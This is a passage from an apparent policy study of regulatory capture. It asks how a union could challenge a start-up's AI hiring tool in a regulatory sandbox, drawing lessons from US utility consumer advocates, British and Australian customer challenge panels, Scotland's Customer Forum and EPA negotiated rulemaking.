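The right to challenge a confidentiality label is the most valuable part of a protective order and the hardest to bring into a sandbox. A price case has a judge, a public hearing and a written decision, but a sandbox project has only the start-up and officials who want the project to go well. Unless someone independent rules on the labels, perhaps another authority or a court, a protective order amounts to little more than the original confidentiality agreement. Those rulings would have to come within weeks, because the project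 may last only six months. The union would also need a lawyer.

### Testing the tool without reading the file

Outsiders may not need the documents if they can test the tool. The authority could let the union's analyst submit applications through a secure connection and see the scores, but not the code or training data. She could send 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one in each pair has a two-year break from work. If the tool shortlisted 300 of the applicants without a break and 240 of those with one, the break would explain the difference. Researchers have long used the same method to detect discrimination by human employers.

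This would solve much of the uninformed group's problem, and the figures would contain no trade secret in the ordinary sense. Several organisations could also run their own tests. A women's organisation that doubted the union's conclusion could then check it, which would restore some of the competition between groups without giving anyone access to the file.

The method doesn't show why the penalty arises or how many real applicants it affects, which depends on who applies for which jobs. The start-up might also later change the version the analyst tested. To find the cause of the penalty and the number of people affected, she would need to work with the start-up's data in a secure room or on a locked-down computer. Statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential records this way, and check the results before releasing them. In a sandbox, whoever checked the results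 would decide what the union could tell its members. If the start-up checked them, it might release only an average that hides the penalty.

### Publishing later, and publishing a dissent

Many secrets lose their value with time, so a rule could require the authority to publish the main results when the tool goes on sale or a year after the project ends, whichever comes first. The one-year limit would stop a company from keeping a failed test secret by never launching the product. Members of the public interest group would then learn what their representative had accepted, and could replace her before the next project.

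A year may be too long for job applicants to wait. Employers could reject thousands of women in that time, and other companies may already have adopted the authority's interpretation. Authorities could ask companies to agree to publication before they join, although it is unclear whether they could require it. If the adopted rules keep the draft's provision on key findings, authorities may be able to publish those findings without the companies' agreement.

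A right to publish a dissent works faster. At the end of the project, the representative could briefly state in public which question she raised, whether she received an answer and whether she accepts the outcome. For the hiring tool, she might state that the authority allowed lower scores for career breaks, that she considers this discriminatory, and that the start-up refused a further test. None of this reveals how the tool works, so Article 78 should permit it, but a cautious union would want the authority to confirm that in writing at the start.

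Without figures, readers can't judge whether the dissent is right. The start-up may call it unfair but be unable to rebut it without disclosing its own results, though that would give it a reason to publish them. The right to dissent would be of little use if the authority could edit the statement first. Other organisations would still learn from a dissent that there was something to look into, and an equality body could then ask for the documents. Members could also notice if their representative had sat through ten projects without dissenting, and ask her why.

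## Power to bring a case: utility consumer advocates

Most US states pay for a consumer advocate, an office that represents customers when an electric utility asks to raise its prices. The advocate can read the utility's evidence, contest it at a hearing and challenge the regulator's decision in court. It can therefore force an answer, while a published dissent can warn the public without anyone having to respond. The advocate's powers come close to tripartism, although Ayres and Braithwaite would also let an advocate prosecute the utility. Many of the offices are more than forty years old, so researchers have had time to measure what they achieve.

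### A rate case, from request to appeal

An electric utility usually has a monopoly in its area, so a state commission of three to seven members sets its prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility begins by reporting its costs over a twelve-month "test year". It may charge customers for running costs that the commission considers prudent, plus a return on capital such as power lines and substations:

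Yearly revenue = running costs + (capital × allowed rate of return)

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a utility with $10 billion of capital. At an 8% rate of return, it may collect $800 million a year on top of its running costs. Typically about half of the capital comes from lenders and half from shareholders. The interest on the debt is fairly easy to establish, but the return shareholders need to keep their money in the company isn't written down anywhere, so the commission has to estimate it. In the example, each percentage point of this return on equity is worth $50 million a year.

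Other parties then join the case, typically including the commission's own staff, the consumer advocate, large industrial customers, cities and environmental groups. The advocate has a right to take part, while other groups may first have to show an interest in the case, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Proceedings* explains for that state. Anyone can comment without legal standing, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026), but comments don't always carry the same weight as testimony.

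The hearing follows court-like rules, according to NARUC's *Serving the Public Interest*, a guide from the national association of state regulators. Under the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Formal Proceedings*, for example, parties can give testimony, cross-examine witnesses, file briefs and ask a court to review the decision. Nobody may discuss a pending case privately with a commissioner. If somebody does, the remedy is to publish the conversation.

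The commissioners then vote on how much of the utility's capital can earn a return, what that return will be, and how to divide the costs among residential, commercial and industrial customers. They must base their decision on the evidence and explain why they preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn it. Much of the advocate's influence comes from this duty, because commissioners have to answer its arguments even when they reject them.

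Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, describe a 2006 case in Illinois. Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for an extra $337 million a year and a return on equity of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission commented on the value of the board's approach and allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. It also accepted some of the board's objections to the utility's expenses and rejected others.

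### Who the advocates are

Rising fuel costs pushed up electricity prices in the 1970s, and most states created their advocates then or in the 1980s. Katz and Schneider (2020), two former advocates, explain in *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* that households faced a collective action problem, because no single household stood to save enough to justify hiring a lawyer and an economist.

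Before the offices existed, commissions could also refuse to admit consumer representatives. Groups therefore had to spend money on arguing for admission instead of on the case, according to *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006).

*Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026) counts advocates in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Most are independent state agencies or part of the attorney general's office. A governor, attorney general or legislature usually chooses the head, and the money comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills. The utilities commission has no control over an official advocate's policy, hiring or spending.

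Utility consumer advocates' offices have 18 staff and a budget of $4.2 million on average, while commissions have 200 staff and $30 million. The median advocate's office has eight people. Advocates therefore have to choose their cases, and a small office may hire expert witnesses only for major ones.

### The effect on returns and prices

Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of US electric utilities from 1980 to 2007, covering 186 companies. States that create an advocate may already be friendlier to consumers, so the researchers controlled for factors such as state politics, fuel costs and the size of the commission's staff, and for unobserved differences between states that stayed constant over time. In effect, they compared each state with itself before and after it created an advocate.

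Utilities also decide when to ask for a review, and tend to ask when they expect a good result. Fremeth and colleagues therefore first estimated the likelihood of a review, then used it to correct their estimate of the advocate's effect on returns. The correction raised the estimate from 0.33 to 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average allowed return of 13.5% in their data.

| Outcome | Estimated difference with an advocate |
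|---|---|
| Allowed return on equity | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Average utility's yearly operating income | $7.9 million (3.7%) lower |
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower |
| Average household's yearly bill, because of the lower return | $6.12 lower |
| Average household's yearly bill, because of how customers share the costs | $42 lower |

In 2009 the average advocate's office cost $1–2 million a year, so the lower return at one utility would be worth several times that. The reduction in return was larger for utilities that dominated their state, reaching 0.59 points for a sole supplier. This fits the idea that small offices concentrate on the biggest companies.

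The estimate is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. Of the 33 states with advocates in the study, 16 had created them in the 1970s, before the data begin, so the before-and-after comparison relies on at most 17 states. Most of those created their advocates in the early 1980s. The model adjusts for interest rates but not for every other nationwide change, so if commissions everywhere were becoming tougher at the time, the estimated effect of advocates may include some of that change.

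Politics is another complication. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied why some states created advocates and found that rising fuel costs made it more likely, but political conditions mattered more. Democrats who controlled a state government were more likely to create an advocate, especially one that represented only households, if they were unsure of re-election. Holburn and Vanden Bergh interpret this as an attempt to protect consumers from future governments. But a government that wanted cheaper electricity may also have pressed the commission for it in other ways.

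Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out with a second method. They used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. Ombudsmen take no part in rate cases, so they shouldn't affect returns directly. This method gave a larger effect of 0.83 points, and they suggested that their main estimate might be conservative. However, they chose ombudsmen because states that have them are probably more sympathetic to consumers, and that sympathy could lower returns even without an advocate. The 0.83 estimate may therefore partly reflect consumer sympathy rather than the effect of advocates.

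Still, an earlier study of the 1980s that Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite found that returns fell by 0.19 to 0.37 points, and the Illinois case shows how an advocate can lower them. The evidence suggests that advocates lower returns, probably by a few tenths of a point. Duncan and colleagues still relied on the 1980–2007 results in 2026, and there appears to be no comparable study of more recent cases.

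### Less capture, or a better deal for households?

A lower return is a sign of less capture only if the earlier return was too high. Rate cases have the kind of benchmark Carpenter and Moss ask for, which is the return investors would require from a company with similar risks. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated this return for electricity and gas utilities with a standard financial model. Over the past three decades, allowed returns on equity exceeded their estimates by one to five percentage points, depending on the assumptions. Comparisons with bond yields and with British regulators' decisions also suggested that US returns were too high.

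By this measure, advocates move decisions towards the public interest. But most states have had an advocate for decades, and the remaining gap is still roughly two to eleven times the effect Fremeth and colleagues found. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis put the cost to customers at about $7 billion a year (range $3–11 billion). Most of this is the excess return itself, but utilities also build more when returns are higher. Each extra percentage point of return raises their capital by 3–4%.

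The excess may have causes other than capture. Commissions often lack financial expertise, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions tend to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions. Commissions that fully litigated a case tended to allow lower returns. This correlation offers some support for more contested hearings, but commissions may litigate the cases in which the utility's request is weakest.

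Utilities ask for a new review quickly when the cost of capital rises, but wait when it falls so they can keep their old, more generous return. This makes one finding on advocates hard to interpret. Fremeth and colleagues attribute the smaller number of reviews to utilities postponing requests for higher prices, which would be good for customers. But interest rates fell for much of the period after the mid-1980s, so some utilities may have been avoiding a price cut. An advocate can ask the commission to open a review, but rarely succeeds because it must prove that the utility's earnings are excessive.

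Households also appear to gain more from other customers than from utilities. Once the commission has fixed a utility's total revenue, if households pay a smaller share, shops and factories pay a larger one. Households save $42 this way, almost seven times what they save from lower returns. Fremeth and colleagues warn that this estimate depends on only three states, which created their advocates between 1990 and 2007. If the estimate is right, the advocate mostly shifts costs among the customers it is supposed to represent, since its mandate usually covers all of them.

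They suggest that this happens because elected politicians appoint most advocates, and households have the votes. Industrial customers already have trade associations and lawyers, so some redistribution may correct an earlier imbalance. Whether it goes too far depends on what each group costs to serve, which the study didn't measure.

The hiring sandbox could produce a similar redistribution. If an employer shortlists 50 people, every woman with a career break who gains a place takes it from someone else. That is fair if the tool had wrongly marked her down. But a union could also win places for its own members at other applicants' expense.

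### Influence outside the hearing

An advocate can contest only what reaches the hearing, but a utility can also try to influence the politicians who appoint commissioners and control their budgets. Until 2005, a federal law barred electric utilities from giving company money to political campaigns. After Congress repealed it, such gifts became legal in 30 states and stayed illegal under state law in the other 20.

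Van Orden (2023), in *Power Play*, used this change to test whether campaign money affects regulation. Compared with utilities elsewhere, those in the 30 states more than doubled their political giving, an increase of about $46,000 a year each. Commissions there allowed returns on equity 0.4 percentage points higher, worth about $4 million a year per utility. If the donations caused the higher returns, each extra dollar donated brought in about $87 of allowed profit.

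This is stronger evidence of capture than a high return alone, because utilities donated most in the years when commissions set new rates, which suggests the donations were meant to influence those rates. The effects were also larger where state law did not limit corporate donations and where the legislature helped choose commissioners. But the comparison assumes that returns in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved together, and states that allow corporate donations may differ in other ways that affected returns after 2005.

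The 0.4 points that utilities apparently gained are almost as much as the 0.45 that an advocate takes away, though the two studies cover different periods. A donation isn't part of the evidence, so an advocate can't cross-examine anyone about it. The advocate's office also depends on politicians. According to Van Orden, the Florida legislature limited the term of the state's advocate, J.R. Kelly, and required renomination. This let it install a former business lobbyist, who helped reach a settlement that gave Florida Power & Light a record rate increase.

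Politicians can also cut an advocate's money. In 2011 Ohio's governor and lawmakers cut their advocate's budget by almost half, and it remains below its 2011 level, according to E&E News' *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*. Georgia's advocate disappeared after budget cuts in 2008, according to state senators who want it back, cited by the energy research group RMI, though Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate. An AI authority would have similar control over a union that it invited and paid each year.

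### Paying private groups

Thirteen states also pay private groups that take part in utility cases, according to *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026). The money usually comes from the utility, which passes the cost on to its customers. California's scheme, the largest, requires a group to show financial hardship and a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision. A judge reviews the claim after the case ends and may reduce it if the group duplicated others' work or charged too much.

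Paying by results discourages groups that only want the fee, but it also excludes those that can't afford to wait for payment. The commission has 75 days to decide a claim, but a state audit found that it met this deadline for only 6% of claims between 2008 and 2012. One group told Westbrook and colleagues that payment comes about 30 months after a case starts, on average. Some groups borrow at 9–10% interest in the meantime. A claim for $226,275 from April 2024 was still pending in October 2025 (California Public Utilities Commission, 2025).

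As a result, a few experienced groups dominate, and people close to losing their electricity often have no representative. The 2013 audit found that some groups got 90–100% of their revenue from the scheme. Such a group has a reason to keep taking part, but also to make arguments the commission is likely to accept.

The courts have further limited when groups can be paid. In 2011 AT&T withdrew its plan to buy T-Mobile before the California commission ruled on it, and the commission paid the groups that opposed the deal. A state appeals court held in 2016 that groups can be paid without a final decision, but only for contributions that appear in the commission's orders. Under such a rule, a union that persuaded the start-up to abandon its hiring tool might get nothing, because the project would end without an order.

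In Michigan, an independent board awards consumer groups about $2.1 million a year in grants and reimburses up to 85% of a group's budget while the case is under way. The board credits these groups with large savings. In one case, the utility DTE asked for a 13.9% increase in household rates and got 6.38%. But the board's figures probably exaggerate the groups' effect, because the board lists the same $124 million saving for two groups that worked on the same case, and commissions often cut utilities' requests anyway.

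Under a new payment scheme, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission awarded $124,318 to four non-profits in 2024 and $20,207 to two in 2025, according to its *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Two of the four had never received payment under the old law. Low-income and consumer groups persuaded the commission to change how utilities disconnect customers and arrange payment plans, and some of these measures would not have come before it otherwise. However, the law allows payment only if the commission adopted at least part of a group's position, so the report covers only groups that succeeded and can't show how often groups fail.

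Westbrook and colleagues drew on interviews and surveys of more than 60 advocates and regulators, nearly all of whom supported such payments. Some said that inexperienced groups slow cases down and that weak or repetitive arguments add nothing. The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-wrote the report, had a claim for $37,883 pending in California, so it had an interest in the subject. The report is useful on how to pay groups, but it doesn't establish how much payment changes decisions.

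### What a sandbox lacks

The hiring sandbox has no public record and no contested hearing, so a union there would have few of the tools that make a consumer advocate effective. Months of private talks between the officials and the start-up would break the rules of a rate case.

The hiring sandbox also has no figure to dispute. A rate case produces a percentage that anyone can compare with the last decision, the neighbouring state's and the cost of capital. Customers can see the result in their yearly bills, and researchers can use it to measure whether advocates make a difference. The nearest equivalent in the hiring sandbox is the gap between the scores of equally qualified applicants with and without career breaks. Even if the authority published this gap, there would be no market benchmark for how large it may be.

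The payment schemes are also hard to transfer to AI sandboxes. A utility can recover the cost of an advocate from customers who have no other supplier, but a start-up has no such customers and can stay out of the sandbox if the fee is too high.

Fremeth and colleagues doubted that their results would hold in other countries. They noted that regulators in the United Kingdom have weaker duties to give reasons and evidence, and so needn't answer the claims of even a well-funded consumer body.

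Katz and Schneider report that litigated cases are no longer the main focus for many US advocates, because working groups, task forces and legislatures now settle much of energy policy. Duncan and colleagues describe almost daily contact between advocates and commission staff in some of these settings. This work resembles a sandbox more closely than a rate case does, but there appears to be no study of whether advocates change its outcomes.

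## A seat without a vote: customer panels in utility price reviews

Britain and Australia involve customer representatives earlier than US rate cases do, but give them much less power. Energy and water networks there write a business plan for the next few years, and a regulator decides how much customers will pay for it. Customer challenge panels question the plan while the company is drafting it or the regulator is assessing it. Unlike a US consumer advocate, a panel cannot take the final decision to court. Its members may spend a year in meetings with managers and engineers, much as a union would in an AI sandbox.

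### Panels attached to the company

Every five years Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, sets limits on how much the privatised water companies can collect from customers. For its 2014 review it required each company to set up a customer challenge group. Each group had to check its company's research into customers' views and challenge the scope and phasing of its plans, according to the Thames Water Customer Challenge Group's *Report to Ofwat*. The energy regulator Ofgem noted in its comparison of approaches, *Consumer engagement in the RIIO process* (2017), that Ofwat kept all the decisions for itself.

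The Consumer Council for Water (CCW), the water sector's official consumer body, was pleased with the results. In *A Step In The Right Direction* (2015), it reported that prices would fall in real terms and that companies had done more customer research than in earlier reviews. But borrowing had also become cheaper, which lowers water bills with or without a panel. CCW also warned that the panels needed to be independent of the companies and to be seen as independent.

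Ofwat required the groups again for its 2019 review. For the 2024 review it only published expectations and let companies design their own arrangements. Although companies were now free to drop the groups, all but one kept a group, and the other appointed a single expert.

The consultancy Indepen studied the results for CCW's *Review of Independent Challenge Groups in the water sector* (2024). It conducted more than 60 hours of anonymous interviews, mainly with the groups' chairs and company staff, and collected 35 questionnaires. Each company paid for its own group, though some paid only the chair. All but one group had an independent chair.

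Eleven of the 16 groups reviewed a draft of the business plan. Three saw a summary or a selection of proposals, one received the draft for information only, and one never saw it. About a third of the chairs said their company had withheld information they needed in some areas. Only one group got everything on time, and a few chairs suspected their companies of using late or piecemeal documents to limit scrutiny.

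One company stopped dealing with its group after the group reviewed the draft plan. Another refused to publish its group's report, although it had published earlier ones. One chair admitted holding back some criticism for fear that the company would scrap the group. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a firm has to win such critics over, but these companies could stop inviting theirs.

Still, every chair and company representative could name something their group had improved. The most common examples were customer research, help for vulnerable customers, and the balance between investment and affordable bills. Just over half the chairs rated their challenge of the plan "very effective". Company staff valued the groups' questions, which customers didn't know enough to ask and regulators were too focused on detail to raise.

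This evidence comes from people with a reason to think well of the groups, since the chairs were rating their own work and the companies had chosen to have them. In some of the best cases, the group's criticism helped the company make a stronger case for spending more, which may have been good for rivers but is not the same as keeping bills down. The groups could also influence only part of the plan, because environmental obligations fix much of what a water company spends. In December 2024 Ofwat let average bills rise by 36% over five years before inflation, and there appears to be no estimate of how much the groups affected that figure.

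Unpaid members of the customer groups were more likely to contribute little or miss meetings, and some members who represented a particular interest ignored all others. A union in the hiring sandbox could fail in either way. Ofwat's guidance made company boards accountable for listening to customers, and the number of groups with an agreed way to contribute to the board's approval of the plan rose from two to 13. Pressure from the regulator therefore strengthened the groups even without a legal requirement.

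Indepen recommended that Ofwat require the groups again, with a core remit and published annual reports that include a log of challenges. Most companies planned to keep their groups, but two decided not to have one while carrying out their 2024 plans because they considered regulatory oversight sufficient.

### Panels attached to the regulator

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) set up its Consumer Challenge Panel in July 2013, and appoints and pays the members. The panel advises the AER on how much electricity and gas networks may charge, and challenges both the networks and the AER, according to the AER's *About the Consumer Challenge Panel (CCP)*. The AER had looked at Ofgem's and Ofwat's models first, as Nous Group's *Review of the Consumer Challenge Panel* (2016) explains, but it set up the panel to work for the regulator.

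A network company therefore can't dissolve a panel that criticises it. Members also work on several companies' reviews, so they can compare one company's claims with another's. According to the AER's page on the *Inaugural panel, CCP I (2013–2016)*, the second panel had ten members over its life, and they worked in small sub-panels under a governance handbook and a conflict-of-interest guideline.

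Nous found strong support for the panel among a wide range of stakeholders (AER, 2016). In 2019 the consultancy KPMG concluded that the panel was effective and should continue, and made 14 recommendations for strengthening it, according to the AER. But the AER commissioned both reviews, and stakeholder support doesn't show that customers paid less. There appears to be no estimate of the panel's effect on network charges like the one for US consumer advocates.

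The panel has lasted, however, and is now in its fourth version. The AER revised the panel's scope in 2026 after another review. But a panel that depends on the regulator is poorly placed to counter capture. A captured AER could ignore the panel's advice or appoint less critical members. Publishing the advice makes this more visible, but doesn't oblige the AER to follow it.

Ofgem, which regulates energy networks in Great Britain, used both arrangements in its RIIO-2 price review, which set charges from 2021. Each network company had to set up an independently chaired group, and Ofgem created its own Challenge Group, as its *Enhanced engagement guidance* describes. The company groups saw the plans as they developed. They sent independent reports to Ofgem on 23 December 2019, two weeks after the companies submitted their plans, and the companies published the reports. A company therefore had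 to expect Ofgem to hear its group's views, even if it disliked the group.

Citizens Advice, a charity that represents energy consumers, had people on some of these groups. Its *RIIO-2 price control enhanced engagement process* concluded that the company groups can make a significant difference to the ambition and cost of business plans. Citizens Advice also wanted Ofgem to keep its own Challenge Group, which could compare companies and examine whether their plans were financially sound. This is a participant's judgement, but it is fairly informed because Citizens Advice saw both kinds of group at work.

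Some of the company groups have since changed. Electricity North West, for example, replaced its group with an Independent Oversight Group once its new price period began. The company says the new group's job is to make sure that customer engagement keeps influencing what the company does.

Under the Australian arrangement, the authority would appoint a standing panel to advise it on every project, including the hiring tool. The panel could compare start-ups, which a union following a single project can't do. Under the English water arrangement, the start-up would choose its own critics and decide when they saw the results.

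### The Customer Forum in Scotland

Scottish Water is publicly owned, and the Water Industry Commission for Scotland (WICS) regulates its charges. In September 2011 they set up a Customer Forum to research customers' priorities and represent customers in the next price review. In October 2012 WICS expanded the Forum's role by asking it to try to agree a business plan with Scottish Water (Littlechild 2014, *The Customer Forum*).

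The negotiators' plan had to fit the Scottish ministers' objectives and the guidance notes in which WICS set out its expectations. WICS also set what Littlechild calls financial "tramlines", limits within which the company's finances should stay.

The two sides reached an agreement, and in 2014 WICS issued a draft decision for 2015–21 that was entirely consistent with it, according to the trade magazine Utility Week. Nobody knows what WICS would have decided without the Forum. Household charges rose by 1.6% in each of the first three years, which was less than inflation at the time of the deal but more than inflation in 2015, when consumer prices barely moved.

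Littlechild called the deal a great success and argued that negotiated outcomes are cheaper and less risky than ordinary price regulation. He had advocated such settlements for years, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Hendry, in a peer-reviewed article also called *The Customer Forum*, argued more cautiously that the approach can work well under the right conditions.

The Forum negotiated again for the 2021–27 period. WICS's *2021-27 draft determination* includes the cooperation agreement that established the Forum and two agreements between it and Scottish Water. In the document it signed with Scottish Water in 2020, the Forum concluded that the company's plan took proper account of customers' views and that implementing the plan would "transform Scottish Water". The document alone doesn't show whether the Forum negotiated a very good plan or whether years of cooperation led it to share the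 company's enthusiasm.

### Why a promise from the regulator gives the group power

The Forum had no more right to go to court than an English challenge group, but Scottish Water needed its signature on an agreement. If the Forum signed, the company could expect the regulator to accept its plan instead of facing an ordinary price review with an uncertain result.

Suppose the company expects WICS, deciding alone, to allow charges to rise by 2% a year, but thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. It might accept a certain 1.7% to avoid the risk and work of a contested review. The Forum can then hold out for 1.7%, but no lower, because below that the company would prefer to let WICS decide. An English group has much less bargaining power, because if it refuses to endorse a plan, the company sends the plan to Ofwat anyway.

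The Forum's bargaining power therefore depends on how strict the regulator is. If WICS were lenient and the company expected it to allow 3%, then by the same reasoning the Forum would get only about 2.7%. If the regulator were captured, the Forum would have hardly any bargaining power. This is a serious weakness in a remedy for capture, though WICS reduced it by publishing its expectations and financial limits before the deal. Those limits also protected customers against weak negotiating by the Forum.

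Scotland had built up a strong regulator first. The OECD describes early price reviews there as adversarial and demanding, and says disputes became less common as Scottish Water performed better and shared more information. WICS still compares the company's costs with those of water companies in England and Wales, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), a review of the water sector for the UK and Welsh governments. Public ownership probably helped too, since Scottish Water has no private shareholders who lose money when customers get a better deal.

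The Commission also lists Florida and Texas among the US states that use negotiated settlements. Florida's record rate increase came from such a settlement, after the legislature had changed who represented customers, so who negotiates matters at least as much as the procedure.

In the hiring sandbox, the authority could announce limits before the project starts, such as requiring the tool to shortlist women with career breaks at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified applicants without them. The start-up and the union would negotiate the tests and fixes within those limits, and the authority would promise to accept their agreement unless it broke the law. If they couldn't agree, the officials would decide, probably later and less predictably, so a start-up in a hurry to sell its product would have good reason to satisfy the union. Setting the limits would be harder than in Scotland,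 where WICS could look at the costs of other water companies.

Scotland has since modified the model. Scottish Water's *Tri-partite MOU Customer Engagement in SR27* (2024) provides for an independent group to challenge the company in the review of charges from 2027. The memorandum describes the earlier Forum as a body appointed to agree the plan on customers' behalf. If the new group only challenges the company, it will lack the power to agree the plan, which made the Forum worth winning over.

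| Body | Who set it up | What it saw | What it could do | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Welsh water groups, 2024 review | Each company, which also paid | Draft plan in 11 of 16 cases | Criticise; company could end its role | Participants name improvements; no estimate for bills |
| Ofgem's company groups | Each company, on Ofgem's instructions | Company's developing plan | Report to Ofgem | Citizens Advice saw effects on ambition and cost |
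| Ofgem's Challenge Group | Ofgem | Plans of many companies | Advise Ofgem | Citizens Advice valued its comparisons |
| Australian panel | AER, which also paid | Several companies' proposals | Advise and challenge the AER | Two favourable reviews; no estimate for charges |
| Scottish Customer Forum | WICS, Scottish Water and a consumer body, by agreement | Draft plan, customer research, WICS's guidance | Agree the plan or withhold agreement | Regulator's 2014 draft decision matched the deal |

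### The 2025 water review and what followed

In July 2025, when public anger about sewage and bills was high, the Independent Water Commission, chaired by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on economic modelling and knew too little about individual companies. It recommended merging Ofwat with the drinking water regulator and the water functions of two environmental agencies. The new regulator's staff would take a "supervisory" approach, getting to know each company and using their judgement alongside the models.

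This would bring water regulation closer to the way a sandbox works, and the Commission recognised the risk of capture. It wanted strict limits on staff moving between the regulator and the industry, and thought a published approach and internal checks on supervisors would reduce the risk.

The Independent Water Commission's proposals on customers were less ambitious. Some of those it consulted had questioned how effective the Consumer Council for Water (CCW) was as an advocate. The Commission suggested that governments consider turning CCW into an ombudsman, which resolves individual complaints, and moving its advocacy work to Citizens Advice. The regulator would have to respond to Citizens Advice, which would give it more power than a challenge group has, though less than a US consumer advocate has.

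The Commission also pointed to an imbalance in who can contest prices. Only a water company can ask the competition authority to redo Ofwat's decision, whereas in energy Citizens Advice can appeal on behalf of consumers. The Commission recommended an appeal process for water like those in other sectors, mainly to make disputes faster and cheaper. If the government copied the energy rules in full, customers' representatives would also gain a form of standing.

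The UK government accepted five of the recommendations the day they were published and confirmed that it would abolish Ofwat, according to *A change in course for the water industry* (CMS, 2025). The government's January 2026 white paper, *A new vision for water*, set out the wider reform, including the single regulator. Citizens Advice (2026) welcomed the planned Water Ombudsman, though it would itself gain a role if the government followed the Commission's advice on advocacy.

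CCW launched 16 Water Voice panels in early 2026, one for each water company, with about 50 customers on each. Loveday (2026), in *CCW launches new consumer panels to hold companies to account*, reports that some members of each panel question their company's senior executives twice a year and can call emergency sessions after serious incidents. At the first meeting, customers questioned South East Water about its supply failures in Kent and Sussex. The company had to write an action plan, which the panel had to approve before CCW published it.

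CCW runs these sessions with a research agency, so the company can't dismiss the panel or set its agenda. CCW's *Consumer panel Terms of Reference* (2025) lets the members choose the topics and reserves the spring sessions for checking whether companies have kept their promises. CCW reports that in April 2026 South East Water's customers asked how the company spent their money and why executives' bonuses seemed to stay high despite poor service. These customers probably know less about business plans than the members of the old challenge groups did. Their approval also covers only the company's promises after a failure, not prices. The panels are too new for anyone to have evaluated them properly.

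Since 1 April 2026, an Ofwat rule has also required companies to involve consumers in decisions that affect them and to explain how they will comply. This is a legal duty, whereas the 2024 review set only expectations. Ofwat's *Customers to have stronger voice in water companies' decisions* (2025) lists the areas the rule covers, including decision-making arrangements and a better understanding of how past decisions affected customers.

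In November 2026 the government announced eight regional water councils to give communities more say over investment, according to Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say* (2026). BusinessGreen reported that an independent Water Watchdog launched later that month to advise and support households and businesses.

On 4 November the EFRA Committee, which oversees water policy in Parliament, asked the government to prevent "regulatory capture" and a "revolving door" between the planned regulator and the industry (*Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting*, 2026). The government had promised a Water Bill by the end of the year, but on 2 December the Liberal Democrats were still demanding it. Ofwat therefore remains in place, and the proposed duty to answer a consumer advocate is not yet law.

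## Negotiated deals and citizens' councils in environmental regulation

US environmental regulation already goes further than British reformers' proposed duty to answer consumer advocates. Since the 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has invited environmental groups to draft rules with industry, and has let individual companies replace some rules with agreements that local people helped negotiate. After a huge oil spill in Alaska, Congress backed a permanent citizens' council to monitor the tankers. Private groups can also sue polluters, whether or not they take part in any of these arrangements.

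### Drafting a rule together

A US agency normally writes a draft rule itself, publishes it, takes comments and issues the final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which meets in public and tries to agree on a draft. Every member has to accept the draft, unless they all agree that less than unanimous support is enough. The agency usually publishes the agreed text as its own proposal and takes comments on it. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990.

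An environmental group on such a committee can withhold its consent, but the agency can then write the rule alone. The committees also make new rules, while Ayres and Braithwaite meant tripartism for applying settled ones, and a sandbox involves some making and some applying of rules.

Critics feared that the procedure would let regulated parties control their own regulation. In a 1996 case, companies that administer student loans claimed that a Department of Education official had promised to accept whatever the negotiators agreed, unless there were compelling reasons not to. The appeals judge Richard Posner thought such a promise would be "the final confirmation of the 'capture' theory" of regulation, and the companies lost.

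Supporters of negotiated rulemaking mostly promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) checked both claims against federal records. He found 35 finished negotiated rules from 1983 to 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of all federal rules. The EPA issued 12 of them, more than any other agency.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Ordinary EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
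| Average time to final rule | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Share that somebody challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |
| Participants whose benefits at least equalled their costs | 85% | 76% |

The saving of three months is doubtful. The count for ordinary rules started at an earlier point in the process, and three more negotiated rules were still unfinished. If EPA had issued these at the end of 1996, the average for negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days. EPA's leaders had often claimed that 80% of the agency's rules ended up in court, which made almost any alternative look better by comparison, but Coglianese traced the figure to a rough guess by staff. Twelve negotiated rules are too few to show that negotiating causes lawsuits, but their 50% lawsuit rate doesn't support the claim that negotiating prevents them.

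Philip Harter, whom the Federalist Society's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes as the principal architect of the 1990 act, called these findings "fundamentally flawed". For example, Congress had delayed a rule on leaks from chemical plants by rewriting the Clean Air Act, and Harter argued that the negotiators weren't to blame. Coglianese answered that Congress delays ordinary rules too. In a 2000 article, Harter recalculated the average for negotiated rules as 751 days, 32% less than for ordinary rules. He also argued that many of the lawsuits had little to do with what the committees had agreed.

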